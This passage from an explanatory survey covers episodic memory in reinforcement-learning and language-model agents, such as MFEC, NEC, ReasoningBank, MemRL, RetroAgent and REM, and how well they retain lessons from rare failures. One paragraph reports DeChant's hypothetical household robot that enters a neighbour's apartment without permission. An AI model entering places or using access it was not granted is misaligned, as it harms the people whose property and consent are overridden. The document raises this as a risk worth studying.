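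Keeping the maximum makes sense in a world without randomness. An agent that once got +10 can get it again by repeating the same actions, so a worse result after the same first action must come from a later mistake. Atari games and Labyrinth were deterministic in these tests, apart from their starting positions. The maximum also doesn't hide a penalty that always follows an action, since there is no lucky return to replace it, so MFEC could learn to avoid lemons.

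When the office robot keeps the maximum, it acts as if every fall came from bad steering. If that is true and the steering has since improved, one safe trip teaches it that the stairs are now the better route. But one safe trip also makes it ignore every fall, past and future, even if the falls happen because the floor is occasionally wet.

Other write rules lead to different errors. The table applies five of them to the returns above and to the robot's ten early falls, at −100 each. The last column shows how many safe trips, at −5 each, the robot needs before the stairs look better than the kitchen route, at −12.

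| What the memory keeps | Value after +10, −1,000 and +8 | Safe trips needed after ten falls |
|---|---|---|
| Highest return | 10 | 1 |
| Latest return | 8 | 1 |
| Running average, step size 0.1 | −81 | 25 |
| Average of all returns | −327 | 126 |
| Lowest return | −1,000 | never enough |

(The running average starts from the first return it receives, so it needs 25 trips here. The earlier figure of 21 assumed a starting estimate of −5.)

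Keeping the lowest return protects the agent from repeating a disaster, but the stored value can never rise, even if the agent improves. The value also doesn't reflect how often disasters happen. Once the robot has fallen on two routes, both have a value of −100, even if it falls on one trip in ten on the first route and one in ten thousand on the second.

An average takes frequency into account, but with a fixed step size, the effect of a disaster fades. After returns of +10, −1,000 and +8, another 28 returns of +10 would bring the running average back above 5, the value of the safe action, even if the danger had not changed. A plain average would need 200. The agent wouldn't deliberately choose the risky action while its stored value was low, but random moves could produce these returns over time.

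A memory could also keep every return, here −1,000, 8 and 10. The designers could then decide how cautious the robot should be without losing any data. If the robot judged the stairs by the average of their worst 5% of outcomes, as in the CVaR methods described earlier, it would need 2,705 safe trips before it preferred the stairs to the kitchen. Storing every return takes more space, and without labels for the policy version or the state of the floor, the robot still couldn't tell whether bad steering or a wet floor caused the −1,000.

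MFEC would erase the record of an occasional disaster mainly in environments where the agent often returns to exactly the same state. In the Atari tests, it found an exact match for 10% to 60% of state-action pairs, depending on the game, but in Labyrinth it found one less than 0.1% of the time. Without a match, MFEC adds a new entry, so a return of −1,000 stays in the table beside the +10 and the +8. If a later lookup finds ten neighbours at +10 and one at −1,000, the estimate is about −82, and the agent avoids the action.

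### Combining retrieval with a slower learner

If stored outcomes are most useful early on and networks do better later, an agent could use both. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) argues for combining them, on the grounds that table-based methods such as MFEC and NEC generalise poorly and DQN learns slowly.

Le, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, built a combination that also replaces the maximum with an average. Their key describes the whole episode so far instead of a single state. A small recurrent network compresses the states and actions into a list of numbers, and the program trains it to reconstruct earlier parts of the episode from that list. At the end of an episode, the program moves the values of the K nearest keys toward the new return R:

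vᵢ ← vᵢ + 0.5 wᵢ ( R − vᵢ )

where the weights wᵢ add up to one. Under some assumptions about the noise, the stored value approaches the true one on average, apart from an error that comes from treating neighbouring episodes as the same.

To choose an action, the program predicts how each option would extend the current episode and looks up the resulting key. It then combines this estimate with a DQN's:

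Q(s, a) = f × Q_memory(s, a) + Q_DQN(s, a)

Another small network sets f, a number between 0 and 1, based on the episode so far. On Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, the agent relied mostly on memory early in training and on the DQN later.

Le and colleagues added random noise to Cart-Pole and two other standard control problems, either by disturbing the rewards or by showing the agent its old state half the time after it had moved. MFEC learned noisy Cart-Pole quickly but never solved it, which they blame on its over-optimistic values. On the harder problems, MFEC and NEC failed to learn. The combined agent was the only one to solve noisy Cart-Pole within 10,000 steps. Without the DQN, its memory performed badly on these tasks, so averaging alone was not enough.

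They also put a trap in a small maze, with a penalty of −2 for falling into it and a reward of +1 for reaching the exit. DQN learned to avoid the trap and the walls but often failed to leave the maze. MFEC did well at first, then became unstable as its memory filled. An agent using only Le and colleagues' memory learned steadily and did best. But the trap was always in the agent's input, and the penalty was small, so the experiment did not test rare catastrophes.

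Under the new write rule, the record of such a catastrophe could fade. If five neighbours share a write equally, each moves a tenth of the way toward the new return, so a disaster fades as in the running average above. Lookups could also hide it, because the program sometimes takes the highest value among the neighbours instead of their weighted average, which brings back some of the optimism. The program chooses between the two at random, and in Le and colleagues' tests, the best mix used the average 70% of the time.

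On 57 Atari games, the combined agent had a median score of 117.2% after 10 million frames, compared with 54.6% for NEC. This again compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the memory.

A 2023 study by Zeng and colleagues, which Boyle and Blomkvist summarise, compared retrieval and replay more cleanly. Three simulated learners did the same navigation tasks. One retrieved stored events to choose its actions, the second used stored events only for replay, and the third learned from experience as it happened, without storing events. Both learners with a memory did better than the one without. The learner that used retrieval improved faster at first, but the one that used replay eventually performed better. Zeng and colleagues suggest that episodic memory may support spatial learning both by guiding immediate choices and by training a slower system.

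### Memory across training and memory within a task

Researchers use the word "memory" for a wide range of concepts, according to *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024). For learning from past mistakes, it matters a great deal how long the memory lasts. MFEC and NEC keep their tables throughout training. Many other agents have a memory that the program clears at the start of each episode, which Pritzel and colleagues call a kind of working memory. It could help the robot remember which desks it had already visited on a delivery, but any record of a fall would be gone by the next delivery.

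Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory, a 2021 system, shows how useful memory within a task can be. Boyle and Blomkvist report that it far outperformed strong competitors at navigating an unfamiliar neighbourhood built from Google Street View images. The agent had a short time to reach as many goals as possible, so it had to plan routes from what it had just seen. This is a different problem from remembering what an earlier version of the policy did wrong.

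*Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended the second kind of memory beyond a single task. The agent originally adapted to a task through its short-term memory but lost what it had learned when the next task began. Ritter, Wang and colleagues added a store that let it recover this information when an old task returned. In a navigation test that Boyle and Blomkvist describe, the agent took a nearly optimal route after finding a goal once, and it earned more reward than any agent without such a store could have.

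Standard benchmarks often give designers little reason to add memory. Pritzel and colleagues mention that adding a recurrent memory to A3C made no significant difference to its Atari scores. A few recent frames usually show most of what a player needs to know in these games.

Even a memory that lasts throughout training can lose its record of a disaster. When a table is full, NEC overwrites the entry that has gone longest without appearing among the nearest neighbours. While the robot still passes the stairs, it looks up "forward" each time, even if it then turns back, so the fall stays in the table. If it always takes the kitchen route and never approaches the stairs, newer entries will eventually replace the fall.

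The keys can also become outdated. NEC's network changes during training, so the top of the stairs may later produce a different key from the one stored with the fall, and a lookup might then miss the record. Pritzel and colleagues rely on the network changing slowly to keep keys fairly stable, and replay can correct old keys when they appear as neighbours. Le and colleagues found that a very large memory slowed learning in their system because outdated keys stayed in it for longer. MFEC avoids this problem by using a fixed random projection, which cannot learn which details of an image matter.

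### Episodic memory or event memory?

Boyle and Blomkvist argue that "event memory" would be a better name for what these agents have. Scrub jays can remember where they hid food, but many animal researchers call this "episodic-like" memory because they can't tell whether the birds feel that they are reliving the past. AI researchers use the term "episodic memory" much more freely, which could give the false impression that there is better evidence for it in a program than in a bird.

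Boyle and Blomkvist use "event memory" to mean an explicit memory that combines several details of a past event, such as what the agent saw and where. It need not include a story, a sense that the event is in the past, or an awareness of oneself as the one remembering. They count episodic control as event memory, but also DQN's replay buffer, which DQN uses only for training. An agent with event memory in their sense therefore can't necessarily retrieve an event when it makes a decision.

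An entry in MFEC may contain too little to be called an "event". It stores a key and a return under an action, with no record of what happened next or which version of the policy was acting. Without discounting, a fall that loses 100 points and a harmless detour of 100 steps at −1 each are both stored as −100. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to add meaning to the states, because human memories include such detail.

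## Memory of past failures in language-model agents

A written note can show why the office robot fell, which a stored return of −100 can't. Suppose a language model steers the robot, and one morning the robot slips on a freshly mopped floor and falls down the stairs. The program then gives the model a log of the delivery and prompts it to explain what went wrong. The model writes, "The floor by the stairs is wet after cleaning. Take the kitchen route before nine." Before the next early delivery, the program finds the note and adds it to the model's instructions.

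Agents with this kind of memory repeat four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. It finds out, or guesses, whether the attempt succeeded.
3. A language model turns the attempt into a written record, such as a summary, a criticism or a general lesson.
4. When a later task resembles the old one, the program retrieves the record and puts it in the model's context.

A correct note shows whether a failure came from a wet floor or bad steering, which a plain average of returns could not show. But the model may identify the wrong cause, the program may not retrieve the note when it is relevant, or the model may not use it.

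Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early version of this loop. After a failed attempt, the model criticises what it did and tries again with the criticism in its context. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2026) that Reflexion retrieves these criticisms only for the identical task, so a robot that fell on the way to one desk would get no warning on the way to another. The newer systems retrieve criticisms across tasks.

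### Fixed and changing weights

Reflexion changes only the agent's notes and does not train the model's weights, so there is no training on corridors that could erase a lesson about the stairs. But the agent can improve only as far as the unchanged model can use its notes.

Fixed weights don't guarantee retention either, because the notes in the model's context can still change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, had a fixed model work through the same set of very hard exam questions ten times while its memory grew. On average, about 4% of the questions it got wrong on a given pass were ones it had previously got right. The figure was 5% for MemP, a rival memory system, and 7% for MemRL without two of its filters.

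The alternative is to train the model while it uses its notes, as *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does with GRPO. A much later version of the policy can then read a lesson from an early version, even if the weights no longer reflect it. In one example from a simulated online shop, the agent picks the wrong item at training step 65, then picks the right one at step 150 after retrieving lessons from similar tasks. The weights also changed between those steps, so the example doesn't show that the lessons caused the improvement.

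### What the agents store about a failure

The systems differ a good deal in how much of a failure they keep:

- ReasoningBank, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), stores short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. A language model first judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer. Successes yield strategies, and failures yield warnings about pitfalls.
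- MemRL stores a summary of each attempt, the request that prompted it, and a score for how useful the summary has been.
- Hassell and colleagues' system stores a question, the correct answer, an explanation of why the model was right or wrong, and a more general insight.
- *Agentic Episodic Control* stores a description of a state, the action with the highest return so far, and that return. It keeps no separate record of failures.
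- RetroAgent stores the task, the lesson, the complete run, whether the run succeeded, a usefulness score and the number of times the program has retrieved the lesson.

RetroAgent keeps the fullest record of the five, but that record omits the training step and the policy version. The program therefore can't distinguish lessons that only an early, less capable version needed from lessons that still apply, except by trying them again.

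Agentic Episodic Control can store a failure and still repeat it. Like MFEC, it replaces an entry only when a new return is higher. Suppose the robot went forward on its only visit to the top of the stairs and fell. The best recorded action there is then "forward", with a return of −100. By the published rule, an agent that consults this entry takes the stored action, so the robot would go forward again.

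### Are stored failures worth having?

Ouyang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. On shopping tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they compared memories built only from successful runs with memories built from successes and failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they used, completed 39.0% of the tasks without a memory. The table gives success rates in percent. Synapse stores whole runs, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores routines that it extracts from them.

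| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| AWM | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 49.7 |

Learning from successes improves ReasoningBank's score by 7.5 percentage points, and learning from failures as well adds another 3.2. The shopping set has fewer than 190 tasks, so 3.2 points is about six tasks. With a difference that small, and only one model and one website tested, the gain from failures could easily be partly luck.

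AWM was designed for successful runs, and it turns each run into a routine for the agent to follow. Its performance probably drops because a failed run in that format looks like advice. ReasoningBank tells the model which runs failed before the model extracts lessons from them, so a failed run can become a warning.

MemRL offers indirect evidence. About 12% of the memories with the highest usefulness scores came from failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these were near misses whose general approach was sound. If so, they may have been useful for what the agent did right rather than as warnings. The main experiments did not test the agent with the failures removed.

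RetroAgent's main experiments don't separate the two kinds either, but they compare the quality of the lessons. Among lessons the agent wrote after comparing a failed run with a successful one, GPT-4o rated 20.1% of those from failures and 17.6% of those from successes as highly useful. The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that failures teach less.

Hassell and colleagues tested how much an explanation adds to a bare record of the correct answer. They gave six fixed models questions from seven datasets, on subjects from medicine to people's taste in films. With five similar past questions and their answers in the context, accuracy was on average 3.5 points higher than with no memory. Adding the explanations raised the gain to 7.6 points. A summary of all the explanations, without any particular cases, raised accuracy by only 3.7 points. Particular cases were therefore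 more useful than the summary, although using both was slightly better, with a gain of 8.1 points.

These were single questions with known answers, not sequences of actions, and the explanations covered the model's correct answers as well as its errors.

### Choosing which notes to retrieve

A memory with thousands of notes needs a rule for picking a few. The simplest is similarity: a program converts the descriptions of the old and new tasks into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. But a similar task may have come with bad advice. MemRL therefore gives each memory a score Q, and after each attempt that used the memory, it updates the score with

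Q ← Q + α ( r − Q )

where r is the reward for the attempt. This is the running average from episodic control, applied to notes instead of actions. MemRL first selects the most similar memories, then ranks them by

(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

with both terms on a common scale. Equal weights (λ = 0.5) worked best. The scores did track results, as the success rate rose from 21.5% with the lowest-scoring memories to 88.1% with the highest.

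A rule that always prefers high scores might never try a new note. RetroAgent adds a bonus for notes that it has rarely used:

score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × [ u + √( ln N / n ) ]

Relevance is the similarity of the two task descriptions, and the program ignores notes with a relevance below 0.4. The usefulness u is a running average of how well the agent did with the note, starting at 0.5. N is the total number of retrievals from the memory, and n is the number of times this note was retrieved, with a minimum of 1. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent did better with α at 0.3, which favours usefulness, than at 0.7, which favours relevance.

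Suppose N is 1,000 and α is 0.3. An old tip about delivery routes has a relevance of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.8, and the program has retrieved it 100 times, so its score is 1.01. A note about yesterday's fall has a relevance of 0.6 and a usefulness of 0.5, and the program has retrieved it once, so its score is 2.37. If the note's usefulness stays at 0.5, it ranks above the tip until the program has retrieved it 15 times.

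The bonus could also bring back a warning that has dropped out of use, without another accident. N keeps growing while a neglected note's n stays the same, so the note's bonus slowly rises. For a note with 15 retrievals, the bonus is 0.68 when N is 1,000 and 0.96 when N is a million. However, the bonus was meant to spread retrieval over more notes, and the experiments did not test whether it preserves warnings.

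Agentic Episodic Control addresses the question of when to retrieve at all. It defines a state as critical if the choice of action there makes a large difference to the return:

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) > a set threshold

At the top of the stairs, going forward might be worth −100 and turning back −12, a difference of 88. In an ordinary corridor, the difference might be 2. Calculating these differences reliably would require accurate values, so the program uses a language model to classify whether the state is critical. If the state is classified as critical, the program looks up the nearest stored state. Otherwise, another language model chooses the action from the current state and a map of what the agent has found so far.

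This is a sensible way to decide when to look for a warning, but the system's memory keeps only the best outcome, so it may not contain the warning. On five tasks in small grid worlds described in text, the system needed between a sixth and a half as much experience as the methods it was compared with, but these tasks didn't involve rare disasters.

### How much of the gain comes from memory?

RetroAgent has the largest reported gains. The table shows success rates in percent for a model with 7 billion parameters. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, WebShop is the simulated online shop, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. GiGPO is a refinement of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps more precisely and has no memory of past runs.

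| Test | Reflexion | GRPO | GiGPO | RetroAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 42.7 | 77.3 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| WebShop | 28.8 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 82.3 |
| Sokoban | 4.3 | 11.2 | 21.9 | 38.3 |
| MineSweeper | 7.4 | 39.3 | 41.1 | 48.2 |

RetroAgent beat GRPO by 18.3 points on ALFWorld, 15.4 on WebShop, 27.1 on Sokoban and 8.9 on MineSweeper. Its leads over GiGPO were smaller, at 4.8, 9.5, 16.4 and 7.1 points respectively. Some of the other methods' figures come from earlier papers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model instead, the same version of RetroAgent was only half a point ahead of GiGPO on ALFWorld.

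Reflexion's low scores show that written criticism can do little for a small model with fixed weights. On Sokoban, Reflexion solved 4.3% of the puzzles, compared with 3.9% for the same model with ordinary prompting.

RetroAgent also differs from GRPO in more than its memory. After each run, the model estimates what share of the subtasks it completed, and the program gives an extra reward:

extra reward = max( share completed − best past success rate on this task, 0 )

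The extra reward helps when every attempt at a task fails, a case in which GRPO alone learns nothing. An attempt that found the right item but bought the wrong size can then score higher than one that never found the item.

Zhang and colleagues tested these changes separately on WebShop. In the middle rows of the table, each addition is made to GRPO with discounted returns, which change how the program adds up the rewards in a run.

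| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7 |
| + notes chosen by similarity | 70.1 |
| + notes chosen by similarity and usefulness | 69.5 |
| + notes chosen by the full rule | 78.6 |
| + extra reward for progress, no notes | 79.7 |
| RetroAgent, without training in reflection | 78.9 |
| RetroAgent, with training in reflection | 82.3 |

About half of the 15.4-point gain came from discounting the returns, which does not involve memory. Notes chosen by the full rule added another 3.9 points, while notes chosen by the two simpler rules made the agent worse. Results for the simpler rules varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 5.5 and 8.7 points), so the size of the harm is uncertain. The extra reward did as well as the notes, and combining the two gave no further gain until the researchers also trained the model to judge its own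 runs.

They then took the notes away from the trained agents. Success on the first try dropped from 82.3% to 77.1% for the best version and from 78.9% to 76.8% for the other. After three tries, the best version solved 99.0% of the tasks with or without notes. Most of what the agent had gained was therefore in its weights. This is useful for ordinary skills, but a lesson in the weights can be forgotten in all the ways described earlier, and they did not continue training to see whether the lesson would last.

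A simple baseline for fixed models is to retry each task without memory. MemRL's comparison covered five benchmarks, including programming, household tasks and exam questions. In ten independent attempts without memory, the models solved 74.3% of tasks at least once, averaged across the benchmarks. Three of the memory systems did worse over ten passes, at 70% to 73%. MemRL reached 79.8%, so its memory provided a benefit beyond extra attempts.

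MemRL's advantage depended on having similar tasks to learn from. Zhang and colleagues ran a version that could use only feedback from the same task, which they describe as conceptually equivalent to Reflexion. On operating-system tasks, which resemble one another, this version solved 71.4% and the full MemRL solved 80.4%. On the exam questions, which have little in common, the restricted version solved 61.0% and the full one 60.6%. If an accident is unlike any other, remembering it may therefore do little to help such an agent avoid the next one.

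### Wrong diagnoses and bad examples

An agent can write a bad lesson if it misjudges whether a run succeeded. When Ouyang and colleagues checked ReasoningBank's judge against the correct results on the shopping tasks, it was right only 72.7% of the time. They then simulated judges of different quality. Accuracy between 70% and 90% made little difference to the agent's success, though a perfect judge gave the best results. The system may be robust to wrong labels, or much of the advice may be useful whichever label the run gets.

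Hassell and colleagues found that their critic's explanations sometimes repeated the model's original error, even though the critic had seen the correct answer. They reduced this by making the critic first restate the correct answer and say whether the model had been right. Even with such explanations, memory barely helped on technical medical statements, which depend on specific facts that questions rarely share. Two of the six models scored at least two points lower with the combined memory than with no memory.

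Comparing runs seems to help models diagnose their failures. In RetroAgent's tests, GPT-4o found invented content in 8.8% of the lessons that the model wrote from a single failed run, and in 3.8% when the model also saw a successful run. For lessons from successful runs, comparison reduced the rate from 15.1% to 11.9%. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar benefit when ReasoningBank made five attempts at each task. The best of the five succeeded on 55.1% of tasks when the model compared the attempts to write its lessons, and on 52.4% when it wrote lessons from each attempt separately. Comparison may therefore help agents learn from rare disasters, because there would be plenty of safe runs to compare them with.

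Training the model to diagnose itself is harder than it looks. The reward for reflection in RetroAgent is

reflection reward = task reward, if the model correctly predicts success or failure; otherwise 0

The paper's analysis gives a failed run a task reward of 0, so recognising a failure earns nothing, the same as missing it. The reward therefore encourages only the recognition of successes. The model's predictions stayed accurate during training, but the agent was also succeeding more often, which would make a habit of predicting success look more accurate. In the version without this training, reflections became steadily less accurate as the agent improved, even though the program supplied the true outcomes.

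Bad notes also do harm when the agent follows them. The MemRL paper describes memories that match a new task's opening instruction but lead to failure several steps later. Without filters for similarity and scale, the agent often reinforced strategies that had worked in one case and used them where they didn't fit. In RetroAgent's tests, an agent that chose notes by similarity alone kept reusing a small set, many of them more than 15 times, whereas the full selection rule used most notes about five times.

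Giving notes to every attempt in a GRPO group also seemed to lower the agent's success rate. On WebShop, the rate was 72.9% when all attempts received notes and 75.3% when only half did, although the second figure varied between runs by 4.3 points. Zhang and colleagues think that attempts without notes keep the agent trying alternatives. Two other systems that combined a general-purpose memory with GRPO scored 54.7% and 62.5% on ALFWorld, well below GRPO alone, but those figures come from earlier work and the set-ups may not match.

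All these results are changes in average success. They show that poor records can make an agent perform worse, but not how often an agent repeats a particular error because it read about that error.

### Average success and rare catastrophes

None of the main results in these five papers measures whether memory prevents a rare catastrophe from happening again. The tests count completed tasks, and a failure usually means a wrong purchase, an unsolved puzzle or a wrong answer. MineSweeper comes closest, since one bad move can end the game, but losses are common. Even the best agent, a version of RetroAgent built on Llama 3.1 8B, lost about 40% of its games, which gave it many failures to take notes on.

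MemRL's cumulative success rate would not show a relapse, because it counts a task as solved if the agent solved it on any pass. An agent that succeeds once and then fails nine times gets full credit. The share of failures on previously solved questions, mentioned earlier, is more relevant, but it counts every failure as equally bad.

In their tests of RetroAgent, Zhang and colleagues also used an indirect measure, scoring how varied the agent's failed runs were. The score, which roughly counts distinct kinds of failed run, was 1.71 for GRPO and 1.97 with notes added. The notes may have discouraged the agent from failing in the same way again, but the untrained model scored 1.89, so they may only have prevented GRPO from making the agent's behaviour more uniform.

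These systems will probably have trouble with rare events. Suppose a judge with ReasoningBank's 72.7% accuracy reviews 10,000 deliveries, all of which went well except one that ended in catastrophe. If it errs equally often on successes and failures, there is a 27% chance that it will label the catastrophe a success and store it as a strategy. Even if it labels the catastrophe correctly, it will also label about 2,730 good deliveries as failures, so the one real warning will be among thousands of false ones. The real odds should be better, because a fall down the stairs is easier to recognise than a wrong purchase, but an agent that deletes the wrong files may not notice the mistake.

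Usefulness scores have a related weakness. Suppose the robot completes 80% of its deliveries on time, and a note about wet floors prevents a fall that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 deliveries. If each delivery counts as 1 or 0, the note raises the average by at most 0.0001. MemRL's theory gives the random variation in a score as

variance of Q ≤ α / (2 − α) × variance of r

With α at 0.1, this allows a standard deviation of about 0.09, roughly 900 times the effect of the note. The warning would score about the same as a note that makes no difference, and lower than any tip that saves time on ordinary deliveries. A larger penalty would not help, because MemRL's rewards lie between −1 and 1 and RetroAgent's success scores between 0 and 1. These limits remove information about how severe the fall was, just as DQN's reward clipping does.

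## Unsettled choices in designing an episodic memory

Research on agent memory has grown quickly. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 218 papers on memory in language-model agents from 2023 to 2025. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found that they deal more with storing and retrieving information than with correcting it, undoing its effects or deleting it.

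A designer who wants the office robot to remember its falls must decide, roughly in this order, what counts as a failure, what to record about it, what counts as a similar situation, when to search the memory, how a memory should change the robot's action, how to treat the falls of earlier versions, what to forget, and who controls the record.

### What counts as a failure

The program first has to divide the robot's experience into events. Suppose the robot passes a wet-floor sign, turns a corner 40 seconds later, skids and falls down the stairs. A record of the last five seconds contains the skid but not the sign. A record of the whole delivery contains both, along with ten minutes of travel that had nothing to do with the fall. In the intrinsic fear experiments on Cart-Pole, short windows gave warnings too late, which favours longer ones. But the right length depends on how far back the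 cause lies, and the program usually doesn't know that when it makes the record.

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when an agent misses part of an event. A household robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Later, when asked to bake cookies, the robot enters the neighbour's apartment by itself because it never understood that the owner had needed permission.

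An episodic memory also needs a way to label the event as a failure. A threshold on the reward takes little computation, but it only detects harms that the designers included in the reward. A person is more reliable but can't watch every delivery. A language model, which ReasoningBank uses as its judge, can watch them all, but its false alarms could make the one real warning hard to find.

A simple automatic detector followed by a human check may be the best compromise. Suppose a shock sensor flags 20 of 10,000 deliveries, including the only fall. At five minutes each, a person could review the flagged deliveries in 100 minutes, while reviewing all of them would take about 35 days without a break. But the sensor would miss failures that involve no shock, such as the robot leaving a confidential parcel on the wrong desk. People may not notice that mistake for days, so someone must be able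 to change the delivery's label later.

Another open question is whether to count near misses as failures. A skid that ends on the top step does no damage, but it carries the same warning as a fall and probably happens more often. Counting it as a failure gives the agent more examples to learn from, but also more warnings to sort through. Nobody seems to have compared labelling rules that count near misses with rules that don't on rare catastrophes.

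### What to record

A program can keep an event as a raw log, a summary or a general lesson. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, compared several forms on 99 software bugs. The benchmark includes 300 successful past runs and identifies the one most closely related to each bug. REM (Reusable Experience Memory) uses a language model to condense each past run into a short, four-part page that records where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix.

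The table shows what happened when the agent received the correct past run in different forms. The third column is the share of the record's file and function names that the agent then used.

| What the agent received | Length in tokens | Share of names used | Bugs fixed, of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | not applicable | 23 |
| Full transcript | 111,000 | 27% | 24 |
| Prose summary | 390 | 46% | 23 |
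| Four-part page | 540 | 65% | 26 |

The four-part page may not have helped the agent fix more bugs, because each row is a single round of tests and results vary between rounds. In three rounds without memory, the agent fixed 23, 26 and 25 bugs. The differences in how much of the record the agent used are much larger, although mentioning a name doesn't prove that the name was useful.

The form of the record also affected how easily the program could find it. With REM's usual pages of about 300 tokens or less, the program found the right past run for up to 69% of the bugs. The best of four earlier systems reached 56%, and one that stored isolated facts of about 12 tokens reached 25%. The benchmark's developers produced the figures for the earlier systems and ran each with its own search settings, so the form of the record may not explain the whole difference.

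All the past runs in this benchmark succeeded, so the experiment doesn't test whether a page about a failure prevents the next failure. A short page can also leave out what matters later. Ding and colleagues warn that summaries can lose the exact name or date that a later action needs. Keeping the raw log as well would let someone check the page against it.

Should the record include the time and the policy version? REM's main fields for coding are files, functions, root cause, fix and tests, with no date or code version among them, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how stored fixes age as the code changes. For the robot, a fuller record of the fall might contain:

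- Time: Monday, 8:10.
- Policy version: after update 41,200.
- What the policy was likely to do: brake 12%, roll forward 88%.
- Conditions: 1 metre per second, wet floor, sign 40 seconds earlier.
- What happened: rolled forward, skidded, fell.
- Label: fall, confirmed by a technician.

The version number takes only a few bytes, but by itself it shows little about how that version behaved. A full copy of the network would show everything about its behavior but take far more space. The action probabilities, which CLEAR and ReF-ER already store for training, take little space and show more than the version number, though less than a full copy. It is not known whether an agent that had all these fields when it acted would make better decisions.

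### What counts as similar

Suppose the robot fell while travelling at 1 metre per second. Its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between wheels and floor, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ at 0.5 on a dry floor, the robot stops in 10 centimetres. With μ at 0.1 on a wet floor, it needs 51. If it begins to brake 30 centimetres from the top step, it stops safely on the dry floor and falls on the wet one.

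A week later, the robot reaches a loading dock with a waxed floor that is just as slippery and ends in a drop. The danger is the same, but a memory that compares camera images probably won't retrieve the fall, because there are no stairs and no water. On another floor, an identical staircase stands behind a locked glass door. The memory probably will retrieve the fall there, because the images closely match, even though the robot can't reach the stairs.

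Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022), in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, show how much the measure of similarity matters. Their agent used episodic control to search for a reward on grids of 20 × 20 positions, and looked up only the nearest key in its memory. They tried four kinds of key. Two kinds ignored the layout of the grid, so neighbouring positions had no more in common than distant ones. A third reflected straight-line distance, and the fourth, called the successor representation, reflected where the agent was likely to go next:

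M(s, s′) = the average discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts at s and moves at random

Two positions on either side of a wall are close in a straight line, but their successor representations differ because the agent has to walk around the wall to get between them.

The kind of key made no difference when the memory could hold every position, since the agent could always find an exact match. But when the memory could hold only a quarter of them, agents whose keys ignored the layout did little better than moving at random. A good measure of similarity is therefore most useful when there is no exact match, as will usually happen with a rare disaster.

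The successor representation would separate the stairs from the corridor on the other side of the glass door, but it wouldn't link the stairs to the loading dock, because the two are far apart on foot. A note such as "the brakes fail on slippery floors near a drop" could link them if the language model identified the right cause. REM's search selects the five pages whose text is most similar to the new bug report, then has a language model choose one. It always returns a page, even if none is relevant. REM doesn't test whether the search can match the same cause in unfamiliar surroundings, because the related past run always came from the same software project as the new bug.

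The designer also has to decide how similar a situation must be before the robot acts on a warning. The stairs normally return −5, a fall returns −100 and the kitchen route returns −12. If p is the chance of a fall, the kitchen route is better when

−5(1 − p) − 100p < −12, which gives p > 7/95, or about 7%

The robot should therefore heed a warning even if 12 out of 13 warnings are false alarms. If the penalty for a fall were 5,000, because it might injure someone, the robot should heed warnings even if only about one in 700 were true. Loose matching makes sense when a mistake would be disastrous, but if it is so loose that the program flags the kitchen route too, the warnings no longer help the robot choose.

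### When to retrieve

An agent can search its memory at every step, once at the start of a task, or only when there is a sign of trouble. REM combines the last two options. The agent gets the four-part page at the start, and the first time one of its tests fails, it also gets a detailed record of the old fix, up to 12,000 characters long, for a single turn. Chen and colleagues varied how the detailed record was handled and ran three rounds of tests on each version. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted by their price.

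| Handling of the detailed record | Share of runs that received it | Bugs fixed | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory at all | 0% | 24.9% | 452,000 |
| Page only, no detailed record | 0% | 26.9% | 374,000 |
| Given at the first change to the code | 100% | 25.3% | 423,000 |
| Given after a failed test, then kept | 56% | 24.9% | 353,000 |
| Given after a failed test, then removed | 58% | 27.6% | 374,000 |

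The full method (last row) beat the agent without memory in all three rounds, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and neither are the differences between the four versions with memory. The 17% reduction in cost is more convincing. The page alone achieved most of the gain, so the timing of the detailed record may matter little here.

A failed test is a good trigger for a coding agent to search its memory, because the failure does little harm and the agent can try again. For the robot, the equivalent trigger would be the fall, when a search is too late to prevent it. If a search takes two seconds, the robot travels 2 metres during the search and then needs 51 centimetres to stop on a wet floor, so the search must begin at least 2.51 metres from the edge. Searching before the delivery begins leaves plenty of time, but the robot doesn't yet have information about whether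 the floor is wet.

The robot could also search its memory whenever it estimates that the choice of action matters a lot. This would work badly for a lesson it has forgotten. If later training has raised the value of "forward" beside the stairs from −100 back to −5, the estimates for its options are again only 7 apart, so the robot doesn't search when it needs the memory. A trigger that doesn't depend on the policy, such as a fixed map of places where the robot has fallen, avoids this problem, but the map wouldn't include the loading dock.

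### How the memory acts

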